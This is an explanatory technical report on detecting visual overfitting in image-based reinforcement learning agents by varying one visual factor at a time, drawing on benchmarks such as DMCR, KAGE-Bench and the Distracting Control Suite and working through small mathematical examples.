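# Testing reinforcement learning agents for visual overfitting by varying one visual factor at a time

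## How an agent trained on images comes to rely on the wrong cues

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and a number called the reward measures how well the agent did. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Some agents observe their environment only through images, and they can collect a lot of reward by relying on parts of the image unrelated to the task, such as the colour of the floor or a clock in the corner of the screen. This is visual overfitting, also called "observational overfitting" in much of the literature. To detect it, researchers keep the task the same, change one visual factor, such as the lighting or the camera position, and measure how much reward the agent loses.

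### From latent state to pixels

The latent state is the set of facts about the environment that, together with the agent's actions, determine what happens next and what earns reward. For a simulated robot learning to walk, it consists of the robot's joint angles and the speed of its limbs, and the actions are the forces its motors apply. A simulator can give the latent state directly to the agent. Grigsby and Qi (2020) point out in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* that such precise readings can be expensive or impossible to get on a real machine, and that a camera is the practical substitute. The agent then has to recover the angles and speeds from pixels. It usually receives several consecutive frames at once, since a single still image does not show speed.

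The process that turns a latent state into an image is the renderer. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an image into an action, or into probabilities for each possible action. One step of the whole loop runs like this:

- the environment is in latent state s;
- the renderer, under visual settings ξ (floor texture, lighting, camera and so on), produces an image o;
- the policy picks an action a on the basis of o;
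- the agent receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state that depends on s and a.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

The visual settings ξ enter this loop only through the renderer. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) combine the renderer and the policy, averaging over the images, into a rule that goes directly from latent state to action. They prove that, for a policy that reacts only to the current image, this combined rule earns exactly the same return on the latent state as the original policy earns on the images. So if changing the visual settings lowers the return, the agent must be acting differently in the same latent states.

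Visual generalisation means keeping performance when only the renderer changes. In the usual "zero-shot" test, the agent trains in one or a few visual settings, then runs in others with no further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defend this strict condition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that current agents often learn too slowly or too dangerously to train in the real world, and that developers would have to repeat any expensive safety audit after every update to the policy.

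### Other kinds of overfitting that look the same from outside

Visual overfitting usually produces a high training score and a low test score. Several other faults can produce the same result, and Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) distinguish them from visual overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*.

An agent with memory can learn the layout of particular mazes, and it will then fail when the walls move, whatever their colour. An agent can also overfit to the physics of its training environment, so that it performs worse when friction or mass changes but not when the lighting does. In a game that always unfolds in the same way, an agent can learn a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. That agent would pass any purely visual test, because changes to the image cannot affect its actions.

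*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) shows how far this sort of memorising can go. The researchers trained agents on games whose levels always came in the same order, with each episode ending at the first failure. In most games, the agents became competent over the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the order was shuffled. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. The result doesn't show whether visual cues caused this failure.

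### The timer in Sonic

Song and colleagues found evidence of visual overfitting in agents that played the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agents earned reward for horizontal progress through 47 training levels and were then tested on 11 levels they had never played. Saliency maps, which mark the regions of the image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

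The timer and the background make sense as cues because both track progress through a level, though neither affects whether there is a pit ahead. The game is deterministic, so during training a given timer reading tends to appear at the same point in a level. The background slides backwards as the character runs forwards.

Song and colleagues then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. In another experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and left the rest of the image unchanged. Mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a standard image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a more elaborate one, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

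Saliency maps alone would be weak evidence, since a region can affect a network's output without being what earns the reward. Training an agent on only the scoreboard proves that the timer is sufficient for a good training score, but not that the ordinary agent used it. The black rectangle experiment provides the strongest evidence of the three because it is an intervention, and the gains of 89 and 120 are two to three times the spread between runs. But Song and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged, and the improvement is modest, roughly 8 and 11 per cent. The masked agents still scored far below 5,000 on the new levels. Those levels differ from the training levels in layout as well as in looks, so the timer is unlikely to account for the whole shortfall.

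The case also shows that the categories above can overlap. In a deterministic game with an on-screen clock, an agent can memorise something close to a script and use the time shown as the visual cue for each move.

### An invariant part and a decorative part

From the Sonic case Song and colleagues abstract a simple model. The agent's observation of state s is

observation = h( f(s), g(s, θ) )

where f produces the part of the image that follows the same rule in every environment (the character, the monsters, the items), g produces the part that varies with a parameter θ (the background, the textures), and h puts the two together. Rewards and dynamics never change. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the g part as "purely decorative", which is a handy name for it.

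In Song and colleagues' model, the decorative part depends on the state s, whereas the changing backgrounds in earlier artificial tests had little or no connection with the agent's progress. Within any one training level, the decoration may carry all the information the agent needs, but the way it encodes the state changes with θ. An agent that ignores g earns the same reward at every θ.

Networks can learn from decoration alone. In a test on a simple control problem, they saw only the g half of the image, so they could score only by learning the code specific to each level. NatureCNN managed this for 30 levels but not for 50. IMPALA managed it for 2 levels but not for 5, and a larger version of IMPALA failed even with 2. How readily a network learns from decoration therefore depends a good deal on its design.

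### Two pixels

The following worked example, written for this report, illustrates the mechanism. It is the smallest case of a linear problem that Song and colleagues analyse in an appendix.

Let the latent state be a single number s, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent outputs a number a, the next state is s + a, and the agent pays a cost of ½(s + a)². The right action is therefore −s, which brings the cost to zero. The agent does not receive s itself. It receives two pixels: a plain pixel that shows s, and a decorative pixel that shows θs. Throughout training θ = 1, so the pixels are identical. The agent multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results:

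a = w₁s + w₂θs = (w₁ + θw₂)s

With θ = 1 this is (w₁ + w₂)s, so every pair of weights that sums to −1 gets the same perfect training score. For example, (−1, 0) uses only the plain pixel, (0, −1) uses only the decoration, and (−3, 2) uses both.

The average cost is ½(1 + w₁ + w₂)², and its slope with respect to either weight is 1 + w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the cost, therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.25, each weight goes to −0.25, then −0.375, then −0.4375, and eventually settles at −0.5. The trained agent therefore relies equally on the two pixels.

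When θ = −1, the decorative pixel changes sign and the plain pixel stays the same, so the screen still contains all the information the agent needs. But the agent's output is (−0.5 + 0.5)s = 0, so it does nothing, and its average cost is 0.5, the same as before training.

Longer training would not have helped, because the difference between the two weights never changes. Song and colleagues prove more generally that, in this linear setting with a single training level, gradient descent cannot remove the component of the policy that depends on the decoration. Their formula gives an expected cost on new levels of 0.25 for one training level, one state dimension and one decorative dimension. The two-pixel agent matches this, with a cost of 0 at θ = 1 and 0.5 at θ = −1, which average to 0.25. According to the formula, the cost falls as the agent trains on more levels. Real networks are not linear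 and do not start from zero, so these results do not predict how badly a given agent will overfit. They do show that an agent can get a perfect training score while relying heavily on decoration, and that ordinary training does not inherently favor the clean solution.

### Why one overall score cannot name the cause

Suppose someone tests agents in a new environment that looks different and also behaves differently. In the two-pixel world, let θ become −1 and let each action count double, so that the next state is s + 2a. Compare the agent that gradient descent found with an ideal agent that uses only the plain pixel. Their average costs are:

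| Weights | Training | Only θ changes | Only the physics changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both things change, the agents score the same for different reasons. The agent with weights (−0.5, −0.5) misreads the picture and stands still, while the agent with weights (−1, 0) reads the picture correctly but overshoots. Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell that the first agent needs better vision and the second needs experience with stronger motors, but the column where only θ changes distinguishes them.

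Procgen, a benchmark built by Cobbe and colleagues, has this difficulty on a large scale. It consists of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. The standard procedure is to train on a limited set of levels, 500 by default, and test on the full range. Agents overfit heavily, and Cobbe and colleagues found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 training levels. But each new level changes the layout, the look of objects, the background, and where and when enemies appear, all at once. Cobbe and colleagues designed it this way to reward policies that are robust to every kind of variation. A single combined score is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes it hard to tell which change caused an agent to fail.

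Kirk and colleagues turn this into a general argument about benchmark design. In an environment that relies entirely on a black-box generator, the researcher picks a seed number and gets a level, so an experiment can vary only the number of seeds the agent trains on. To measure generalisation along one factor, the researcher would have to label the levels afterwards or take the generator apart, and either would take a great deal of work. Kirk and colleagues prefer environments with controllable factors of variation, meaning properties that the researcher can set one at a time. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 used black-box generation at least in part, and just 10 varied only what the agent observes. They recommend combining controllable factors with generators, which may be the only good source of varied layouts. They cite Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which the generator lays out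 the floors and the researcher controls the visual features.

Exposing a game generator's settings does not always make it possible to test visual factors. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote Procgen to expose more than 200 settings across its 16 games. The groups of settings they describe cover game mechanics, rewards, the agent's abilities, map complexity and features specific to each game, but not appearance.

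Bertoin and Rachelson, who use Procgen to test a remedy for observational overfitting, define the problem more broadly than Kirk and colleagues would. They treat all the levels of a game as one decision problem, so an agent that fails on a new level has failed to generalise to new states. By this definition, a better Procgen score does count as less overfitting. But it does not show that the agent has stopped relying on backgrounds, because an agent that only got better at unfamiliar layouts would also score higher. Cherepanov and colleagues still had this complaint about Procgen and similar benchmarks in 2026, because a fall in score may come from sensitivity to the picture, a change in the task, or an interaction between the two.

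## Which visual changes touch the information the task needs

A test that changes one visual factor can trace a drop in reward to that factor, but it does not show whether any agent could have avoided the drop. For example, giving the floor under a walking robot a new texture and turning off the lights are both purely visual changes, because they leave the dynamics and rewards alone. The robot's legs are still visible on the new floor, so a drop in reward there suggests that the agent relied on the wrong part of the image. In the dark, the image no longer shows the legs and even an ideal agent would stumble, so a drop in reward is no evidence of a fault in the agent.

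### Four classes of change

To sort a change, first check that the dynamics and rewards are the same as before. Then ask two questions about the image. Could an agent, in principle, still work out the latent state from it? And does one rule for reading the state work on both the old images and the new ones? The answers give four classes:

| Class | Dynamics and rewards | State readable from the new image? | One reading rule for old and new? | Example |
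|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance change | Same | Yes | Yes | New floor texture |
| Geometric change | Same | Yes | Only with a correction for the camera, if at all | New camera angle |
| Removal of information | Same | No | No | Darkness |
| Change of task | Different | Yes or no | Yes or no | Lower friction |

In the two-pixel example, flipping θ from 1 to −1 is an appearance change, because the rule "read the plain pixel" works in both worlds. Without the plain pixel, the agent would see only θs. It could still read the state in each world separately, but a pixel value of 0.7 would mean s = 0.7 when θ = 1 and s = −0.7 when θ = −1, so no single rule would work in both.

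*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of recorded robot behaviour, includes a task in which a four-legged robot has to reach a green sphere whose position in a maze changes from episode to episode. In one version of the data, the renderer leaves the sphere out, so no agent can tell from the images where to go. In other recordings the hidden goal always stays in one place, so an agent can learn its location from the demonstrations without seeing it. Leaving an object out of the image therefore removes needed information only if the object varies between episodes.

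Some changes that look cosmetic belong in the last class. A simulator may store a surface's colour next to its friction, and a careless edit can alter both. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench on a game called KAGE-Env, which has its visual and physical settings in a single configuration file. The benchmark keeps the physics the same by pairing each training configuration with a test configuration that differs only in a visual setting.

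### The test in symbols

Write O_ξ(s) for the image of latent state s under visual settings ξ, and z(s) for the part of s that the agent needs in order to act well. If the agent receives several frames at once, O_ξ(s) stands for the whole stack. A decoder is any function that takes an image and returns a value of z. With training settings ξ and test settings ξ′, the two questions become:

- **Readable:** is there a decoder D′ with D′(O_ξ′(s)) = z(s) for every state s?
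- **Shared:** is there one decoder D with D(O_ξ(s)) = z(s) and D(O_ξ′(s)) = z(s) for every state s?

The test images are unreadable when two states with different z produce the same test image. Even if the training images and test images are each readable on their own, no single decoder can work for both when a training image and a test image match pixel for pixel but come from states with different z.

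Taken literally, the condition for a shared decoder is too easy to meet. A side view and a view from above never look alike, so a decoder could tell them apart and apply an unrelated rule to each. It helps to split the decoder into a step that locates the body parts in the image and a step that converts those locations into joint angles. A new floor texture may make the body harder to find, but it doesn't change the conversion, as a new camera angle does. One decoder can still handle both views if it also works out where the camera is, which requires some clue to the camera's position in the image.

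No real decoder is exact, so a tester would accept any error too small to change the agent's actions much. What an image must show also depends on the choice of z. Ortiz and colleagues list the walker's state as 24 numbers for orientations, height and joint velocities. These don't include horizontal position, so an image of the walker does not have to show how far it has walked.

In a related test, Ortiz and colleagues froze the part of each trained network that compresses images into a short code, then trained one decoder to recover the latent state from the code and another to recover the image. In the walking and running tasks with visual distractions, the networks that controlled the robots best had codes that gave the most accurate states and the least accurate images, because the codes kept information about the joints and discarded the scenery. Velocities were the hardest quantities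 to predict, even from three frames.

An accurate decoder in this kind of test proves that the information is in the image, but an inaccurate one doesn't prove that it is missing. The network may have discarded the information, or the decoder may have needed more training.

### The seven factors in DMCR

Grigsby and Qi built DMCR from ten domains of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. A domain is a body in its setting, such as a two-legged walker or a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the ten domains provide 24 tasks. Camera, lighting, body colour and floor texture apply to all ten. The other three factors do not:

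| Domain | Target colour | Background | Reflectance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | No | Yes | Yes |
| Walker | No | Yes | Limited effect |
| Hopper | No | Yes | Limited effect |
| Cartpole | No | Yes | No |
| Finger | No | Yes | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Ball in Cup | No | Yes | No |
| Fish | Yes | No | No |
| Reacher | Yes | No, unless the camera moves | No |
| Humanoid | No | No | No |

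Changing the **floor texture or background** usually affects only appearance, because the robot stays in the same place in the picture. DMCR has more than 300 floor textures, including rock, grass, sand, ice and concrete, and more than 100 landscape photographs as backgrounds. But if the camera travels with the robot, the floor sliding past is a clue to the robot's speed, and a floor with no visible pattern would remove that clue.

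**Body colour** can be any colour a screen can show. **Target colour** applies when the scene contains a second object, such as the glowing target that the arm in Reacher must reach. Recolouring either one is an appearance change as long as shape or position still identifies the object. But suppose a scene held a red target and an otherwise identical blue decoy, and the test swapped their colours while the reward stayed with the original target. Although only colours had changed, no decoder could be right in both training and testing, because some test images would exactly match training images but require the opposite movement.

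**Reflectance** controls how visible the robot's reflection is on the floor. The reflection repeats information visible in the body, so changing it removes nothing the agent needs. Grigsby and Qi include reflectance as a check for extreme overfitting.

Lighting can vary in position, ambient level and diffusion, and the camera can vary in position and rotation. Both need limits because a large enough change would hide the robot or leave it out of the frame. Grigsby and Qi generated many images for each domain and chose ranges that varied the scene without hiding important information. They say several of these ranges are far more conservative than they could have been.

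Readers can also use the table to spot uninformative results. The humanoid's default view does not show the background, so an agent that keeps its full score when the background setting changes has not shown that it can handle a different background. In Reacher, the camera normally looks straight down, and moving it brings some of the background into view, so changing only the camera setting also adds scenery that was absent from the training images.

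### How range and scene change the class

A factor's class can depend on how much the factor is varied. Lighting is an example, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a leg has the value 60 and the floor behind it has the value 50, reducing the brightness to a tenth gives 6 and 5. The leg is faint but still distinct, so this is an appearance change. At a fiftieth of the original brightness, the values become 1.2 and 1.0, which both round to 1, so no decoder can recover the leg from those pixels.

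Changing the body colour can make the robot hard to see if the new colour matches the background. Suppose the floor has one flat, mid-range colour and the test draws the body colour uniformly from the full range. About one draw in 470 falls within 16 levels of the floor on all three colour channels, and about one in 60 within 32 levels. In a test with 100 random colours, one or two robots might therefore blend into the floor quite badly, though shading and shadows would still reveal some of the outline. This would barely lower the average score, but someone who looked only at the worst result could mistake camouflage for overfitting.

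A camera can pass through several classes as it turns. Picture a leg that swings forwards and backwards, seen exactly from the side by a distant camera, and let α be its true angle from the vertical. If the camera turns by an angle β around the robot, the leg's forward reach appears shorter by a factor of cos β while its height stays the same. The angle in the picture becomes

α′ = arctan(tan α · cos β)

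For a leg at 45 degrees:

- with β = 5°, the picture shows 44.9°, and the old reading rule is almost exactly right;
- with β = 60°, the picture shows 26.6°, so the old rule is badly wrong, but a decoder that knows β can correct it;
- with β = 90°, the picture shows 0°, and a leg swung forwards looks the same as a leg swung backwards.

The last view removes information, apart from small differences in size that a nearer camera would pick up. Grigsby and Qi make a similar distinction. They write that slight camera movements alter the pixels "without meaningfully changing the information within them", whereas a new angle may give the agent "an entirely different observation". They therefore restricted DMCR to minor shifts and tilts.

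A small shift can matter in a task that depends on exact positions. When Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on randomly cropped and resized images of their platform game, the agents almost never finished a level, even under the training visuals. Covering random patches of the image with colour did not prevent learning. The researchers suspect, but did not separately test, that cropping and resizing disturbed the on-screen positions an agent needs to judge the distance to a cliff and time its jump.

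### A cart, a sliding camera and no landmark

Consider a cart on a long rail. It carries a pole, and the agent has to balance the pole while keeping the cart near the middle of the rail. Let x be the cart's position, with x = 0 at the middle, and let c be the sideways position of the camera. The cart then appears on the screen at

u = x − c

During training, c = 0, so the agent can read x directly from u. For the test, the camera moves half a metre along the rail. The agent could still compute x exactly from u, but the correct rule is now x = u + 0.5.

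Suppose the image shows only the cart and the pole. When the cart appears at the centre of the screen, it is in the middle of the rail if the camera offset c is 0, but half a metre from the middle if c = 0.5. The two images are identical, but the cart should stay where it is in the first case and move back in the second. No decoder can be correct for both cameras, however much training data it gets. Stacking frames does not help, because they all share the same offset. Watching for longer does not help either, because the cart and pole move in the same way everywhere on the rail until the cart reaches an end.

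If a post stands at the middle of the rail, it appears on the screen at v = −c, and the simple rule x = u − v is correct for every camera position. Without a landmark, x can't be read from the image. DMCR's default checkerboard floor would be less useful than the post, because its pattern looks the same again after the camera has moved by one full repeat.

The agent may not learn the right rule even with the post in view. While c = 0, the post always appears at v = 0. If the agent is linear and multiplies u and v by separate weights, the weight on v has no effect on the output, so training never adjusts it. The agent learns to use u alone and fails when the camera slides.

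This agent fails for a different reason than the two-pixel agent, which relied on decoration. It uses the cart's position on the screen, as a competent agent should, but it never had to correct for the camera's position in training. Grigsby and Qi reason that if environments vary only in appearance, any loss in performance must come from overfitting to visual features irrelevant to the task. That inference is sound for a new floor texture but not for a displaced camera.

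Changing the camera can remove information the agent needs here because the task depends on the cart's position, x. If the agent only had to keep the pole upright, wherever the cart was, both cameras would show everything it needed. The same applies to the walker, because its state does not include how far it has travelled.

### Is the viewpoint irrelevant to the task?

Ortiz and colleagues list camera viewpoint and background among "control-irrelevant factors". Their formal model splits the state into a part that matters for control, such as joint positions and velocities, and a part that affects neither the robot nor the reward. They put viewpoint, background and body colour in the second part, so the best action depends only on the first.

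Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six publicly released robot policies, which take images and a written instruction, on simulated manipulation tasks. Every policy succeeded at least 96.5 per cent of the time in unaltered scenes. Average success fell to 95.42 per cent under changed lighting and to 58.26 per cent under changed camera viewpoints. They argue that this is because the policies largely absorb changes such as lighting, whereas camera shifts "alter the mapping between image evidence and action-relevant geometry".

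The numbers are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Camera shifts and lighting changes cannot be measured on a common scale, so the camera shifts may simply have been larger. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that overall success rates do not show why an episode failed. They treat the results for three of the six policies as provisional. The averages for the other three are about 60 and 95 per cent, so the gap does not depend on the provisional results.

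The two accounts are compatible. Ortiz and colleagues are right that moving the camera does not change which action is best in a given state, and Wang and colleagues are right that it changes how the agent must infer the state from the image. An agent that works from several viewpoints may have to estimate the camera's position and use it to correct its reading of the image before discarding that estimate, whereas it can ignore a landscape photograph from the start.

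Calling viewpoint irrelevant also requires an assumption about the image. Ortiz and colleagues use a model that assumes an observer can recover both parts of the state, including the viewpoint, from what the agent sees. They write that stacking three frames guarantees this. It doesn't for the cart on a bare rail, because three frames show the cart's speed but not its position.

Their experiments suggest that the assumption does little harm in at least one domain. They trained agents by behavioural cloning (imitating a skilled controller's recorded actions) on images with random backgrounds, body colours and fixed camera positions, then tested them on new combinations from the same ranges. The walker agent scored 932, compared with 960 for an agent given the latent state directly. One policy can therefore infer the walker's state well enough from many viewpoints, at least within those ranges.

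The cheetah scored 493 from images and 890 from states, and the humanoid scored 103 from images and 780 from states. These gaps could arise because some views hide a limb or because the rule for reading the state from an image is hard to learn. The humanoid scored only 587 from images even without visual variation, so difficulty in learning must explain part of its gap.

### Seven distractors identical to the agent

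The same doubt affects a result from KAGE-Bench. Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents to control a teal circle in a game with no other teal circles on the screen, then added seven as distractors. The share of successful episodes fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The circle still covered 87 per cent of its usual distance, so the agents mostly kept moving but rarely got far enough to succeed.

The distractors change only the image, not the dynamics or the rewards, but they may still remove information. The screen now contains eight identical circles, and if the real one swaps places with a copy, the picture can stay the same while the latent state changes. An agent with no other clues would pick the right circle one time in eight. An agent with memory could check which circle responded to its actions, but these agents received only a single frame. Even from a single frame, an agent could learn to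 rule out some copies if they appear where the character could never stand.

In another pair from the benchmark, the distractors were indigo circles, and success fell from 0.99 to 0.57. Colour still identified the real circle, so missing information cannot explain the drop, and the agents must have misread the image. Identical copies reduced success far more, as expected if they also hid the agent's position. But similar-looking distractors are not always harmful. When agents controlled a skeleton, adding other skeletons lowered success only from 0.70 to 0.69.

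A policy that ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps has a success rate of 0.59. An agent with no usable information could therefore do much better than 0.06, so the copies must have caused wrong actions as well as possibly hiding the right ones. The comparison is limited because the game penalises jumping. The blind policy earns a return of about −5,000, while the agents facing seven copies earned about −618. Those agents had trained to maximise return, so they had little reason to adopt the blind policy.

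Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the lost return comes from the agents' actions, but they do not show that an agent that sees one frame at a time could have followed a better policy. Training new agents with the seven copies on screen would help decide between the two explanations, since a high score would show that a single frame still contains enough information to play well.

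## Building test environments that differ in one visual factor

To measure how one visual factor affects an agent, a researcher needs two environments that are the same in every other respect. Building them takes five steps:

1. Freeze the dynamics and the rewards.
2. Give the appearance and the starting position separate random seeds.
3. Switch on one factor and leave the others at their training values.
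4. Set how far that factor may vary.
5. Decide which appearances the agent trains on and which it meets in the test.

DMCR, KAGE-Bench and *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) handle these steps differently. *The Distracting Control Suite* added changes of camera, colour and background to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which DMCR also extends.

### Freezing the task and separating the seeds

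The safest way to keep the task fixed is to change only what the renderer uses. Stone and colleagues alter colours, camera position and background just before the simulator draws each image, and leave the physics unchanged. Keeping the task fixed takes more care in KAGE-Env, because some of its 93 settings affect the task. The "layout" group, for example, contains the colour of the platforms and the height of the steps the character climbs. So when Cherepanov and colleagues change the platforms from cyan to red, they keep the step settings the same in both configurations.

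A tester can check that the task is the same in both environments by starting them in the same latent state, replaying the same recorded actions in each, and comparing the states and rewards. Any difference beyond rounding error means the visual change has affected the task.

This check requires control over the starting state, which is one reason to separate the seeds. In the original DeepMind Control Suite, a random seed determines the robot's starting position. Grigsby and Qi renamed it the dynamics seed and added a visual seed that determines the floor, background, colours, lighting and camera. Visual seed 11 gives the same look every time, in every task that uses the same robot, and visual seed 0 gives the default look. If one seed controlled everything, each new appearance would come with a new starting position, and a low score could result from either an unfamiliar floor or an awkward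 start.

Grigsby and Qi test each agent on 100 visual seeds with three dynamics seeds each, for 300 episodes in total, so the score for any single appearance comes from only three starts. They also moved the default camera in some tasks to show more of the floor or background, so a tester should measure the baseline score in DMCR rather than copy it from published results on the original suite.

### Switching on one factor

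DMCR can vary each of its seven visual factors separately. The documentation for its code, *dmc remastered*, describes a "vary" argument that takes a list of factors. The program changes a factor in the scene file only if that factor is on the list. If the list contains only the floor, 100 visual seeds produce different floors in an otherwise default scene.

KAGE-Bench uses fixed pairs instead. Cherepanov and colleagues group their 34 pairs by factor: ten for backgrounds, nine for filters that alter the whole image, six for distractors, five for the character's appearance, three for lighting effects and one for platform colour.

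The paper states that exactly one parameter changes in each pair, but this is not quite true. One pair replaces a teal circle with a pink line, which changes both shape and colour. Readers can still compare the two effects, because one other pair changes only the shape and another changes only the colour. A further pair goes from no light effects to four point lights, although the configuration file has separate settings for turning point lights on and for choosing their number.

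Test designers partly choose what counts as one factor. Stone and colleagues recolour every object in the scene, whereas DMCR has separate colour toggles for the robot and the target. If an agent fails when every object is recoloured, the tester doesn't know which object's colour mattered.

Changing one visual factor can also change another. Stone and colleagues show videos on the distant backdrop, which the floor would hide in some tasks, so they set the floor's opacity separately for each task. The floor is fully transparent in Reacher and fully solid for the cheetah and the walker, where it matters to the task. In the other three tasks, its opacity is 30 per cent. A background test in Reacher or those three tasks therefore also changes the floor, unless the agent trained with the same see-through floor. Stone and colleagues do not specify whether it did.

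### Setting the range

Grigsby and Qi set their ranges by eye, as described above, and DMCR draws each camera and lighting value uniformly from a range specific to the robot. Stone and colleagues use adjustable scales from 0 to 1. If β is the camera setting, the camera can turn by up to 90β degrees in each of three angles, and its distance can range from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. On the colour scale, β is the largest change allowed in each colour channel, as a fraction of the full range:

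| β | Largest camera angle | Camera distance (default = 1) | Largest colour change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 18° | 0.90 to 1.30 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.75 to 1.75 | 128 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.50 to 2.50 | 255 |

A scale lets a tester find the point at which performance starts to fall, but it does not keep the change within one class. At β = 1, the camera range includes the 90-degree view in which a leg swung forwards looks the same as a leg swung backwards. The scales are also not comparable with each other, because there is no basis for treating a camera turn of 18 degrees as equal to a colour change of 51 levels.

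Stone and colleagues can vary the background by changing either how heavily they blend a video into the original sky or how many different videos they use, up to 60. Only the blending weight affects how much an individual image differs from the original. Using more videos makes the backgrounds more varied, which matters mostly when the agent trains on them.

A visual change can stay constant for a whole episode or drift from frame to frame. A drifting camera makes a stationary robot appear to move, so it can distort the agent's estimate of the robot's speed as well as its position.

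KAGE-Bench shows why a filter's range needs checking, since several of its pairs use a filter at the end of its range. The contrast pair uses a setting of 128, where 1 leaves the image unaltered. According to the configuration file, the filter scales the image around mid-grey (value 128). If it multiplies each value's distance from mid-grey by the setting, every value above 128 becomes 255 and every value below 128 becomes 0. A platform with the value 140 would then vanish against a sky with the value 220. The game's default cyan platforms would still stand out against its default black background, so with those colours the agent may well still have the information it needs. The pair that darkens the edges of the image uses a strength of 10, although a comment in the configuration file gives the expected range as roughly 0 to 1.

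Some researchers also choose ranges according to how agents perform. Stone and colleagues ran experiments to find "easy" and "medium" levels for the methods they were testing. Cherepanov and colleagues ran a trial sweep with a standard agent, then selected pairs that caused a mix of severe and mild losses. Because they selected the pairs this way, the average loss over the 34 pairs is not an estimate of the loss from a typical visual change. They warn that the order of difficulty could differ for other agents.

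### Fixing the training and test appearances

In the simplest design, used by Grigsby and Qi, the agent trains on the default appearance and is then tested on 100 others. When the agent trains on many appearances, the tester has to reserve some for testing. Stone and colleagues, for example, take their training and test backgrounds from separate sets of videos.

Including the training appearance in the test makes the drop in performance look smaller. In one experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on a black background and tested them on growing sets of colours that always included black, with an equal share of episodes for each colour. An agent that always succeeds on black and always fails on everything else would score 0.50 with two colours and 0.20 with five. Its score would fall as colours were added, even though it failed equally on all the new ones.

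### Why the gap must come from the images

If the tester has followed these steps, any performance gap between the two environments must come from the changed images. Cherepanov and colleagues prove this using the combined rule introduced earlier, which maps latent states directly to actions.

Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the renderer produces image o when the latent state is s, and let π(a | o) be the probability that the agent picks action a when it receives image o. The probability that the agent picks a in state s is then an average over all the images it might receive:

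π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. Suppose a character has reached a cliff. The renderer draws a dark sky three times out of four and a bright sky otherwise. The agent jumps with probability 0.9 under a dark sky and 0.1 under a bright one. Its overall probability of jumping at the cliff is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the test environment has a bright sky three times out of four, the probability of jumping becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The agent jumps less than half as often at the same cliff, even though its network has not changed.

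The proof then follows an episode forwards. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an image can influence the future only by influencing the action. This means that "draw an image, then choose an action from it" can be replaced with "choose an action from π_ξ" without changing the probability of any sequence of states and actions. The return depends only on that sequence. Its expected value J is therefore the same whether π acts on images in the environment M_ξ or π_ξ acts on latent states in the underlying task M:

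J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M)

Subtracting the same equation for the test settings ξ′ gives the gap:

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M)

A visual gap is thus a difference between two state policies in the same task. In the two-pixel example, the agent follows a = −s when θ = 1 and a = 0 when θ = −1, and the costs of these policies differ by 0.5, which is the whole gap. The theorem also covers success rates and distance travelled, because they depend only on states and actions.

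### Two assumptions in the proof

The proof applies only to agents with memoryless policies, such as Cherepanov and colleagues' single-frame agents. Grigsby and Qi's agents receive three frames at once, so their actions depend on several recent states, and a rule based only on the current state can't reproduce them. The main conclusion still holds because the environments differ only in their images, but the comparison is then between two rules that turn a recent history into an action.

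The proof also assumes that each image is drawn afresh, depending only on the current state. But in KAGE-Env, the program often picks a background at the start of an episode and keeps it. Suppose a level has ten cliffs, half the episodes have a black background and half have a white one, and an agent always jumps at cliffs when the background is black and never when it is white. The agent clears all ten cliffs in half the episodes. The averaged policy π_ξ would jump with probability 0.5 at each cliff and clear all ten about once in a thousand episodes. A tester can avoid this error by applying the theorem to each background separately and then averaging the returns. Cherepanov and colleagues' definition of performance over a set of appearances allows for this.

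### The missing control

The theorem implies that the changed images cause the gap, but it does not show that the agent overfitted. It also applies to a test in the dark, where no agent could do well.

The tester can check whether the altered images contain enough information for the task by training a new agent on them, using the same method and amount of training. If the new agent scores well, the images contain enough information, and the original agent failed to use it.

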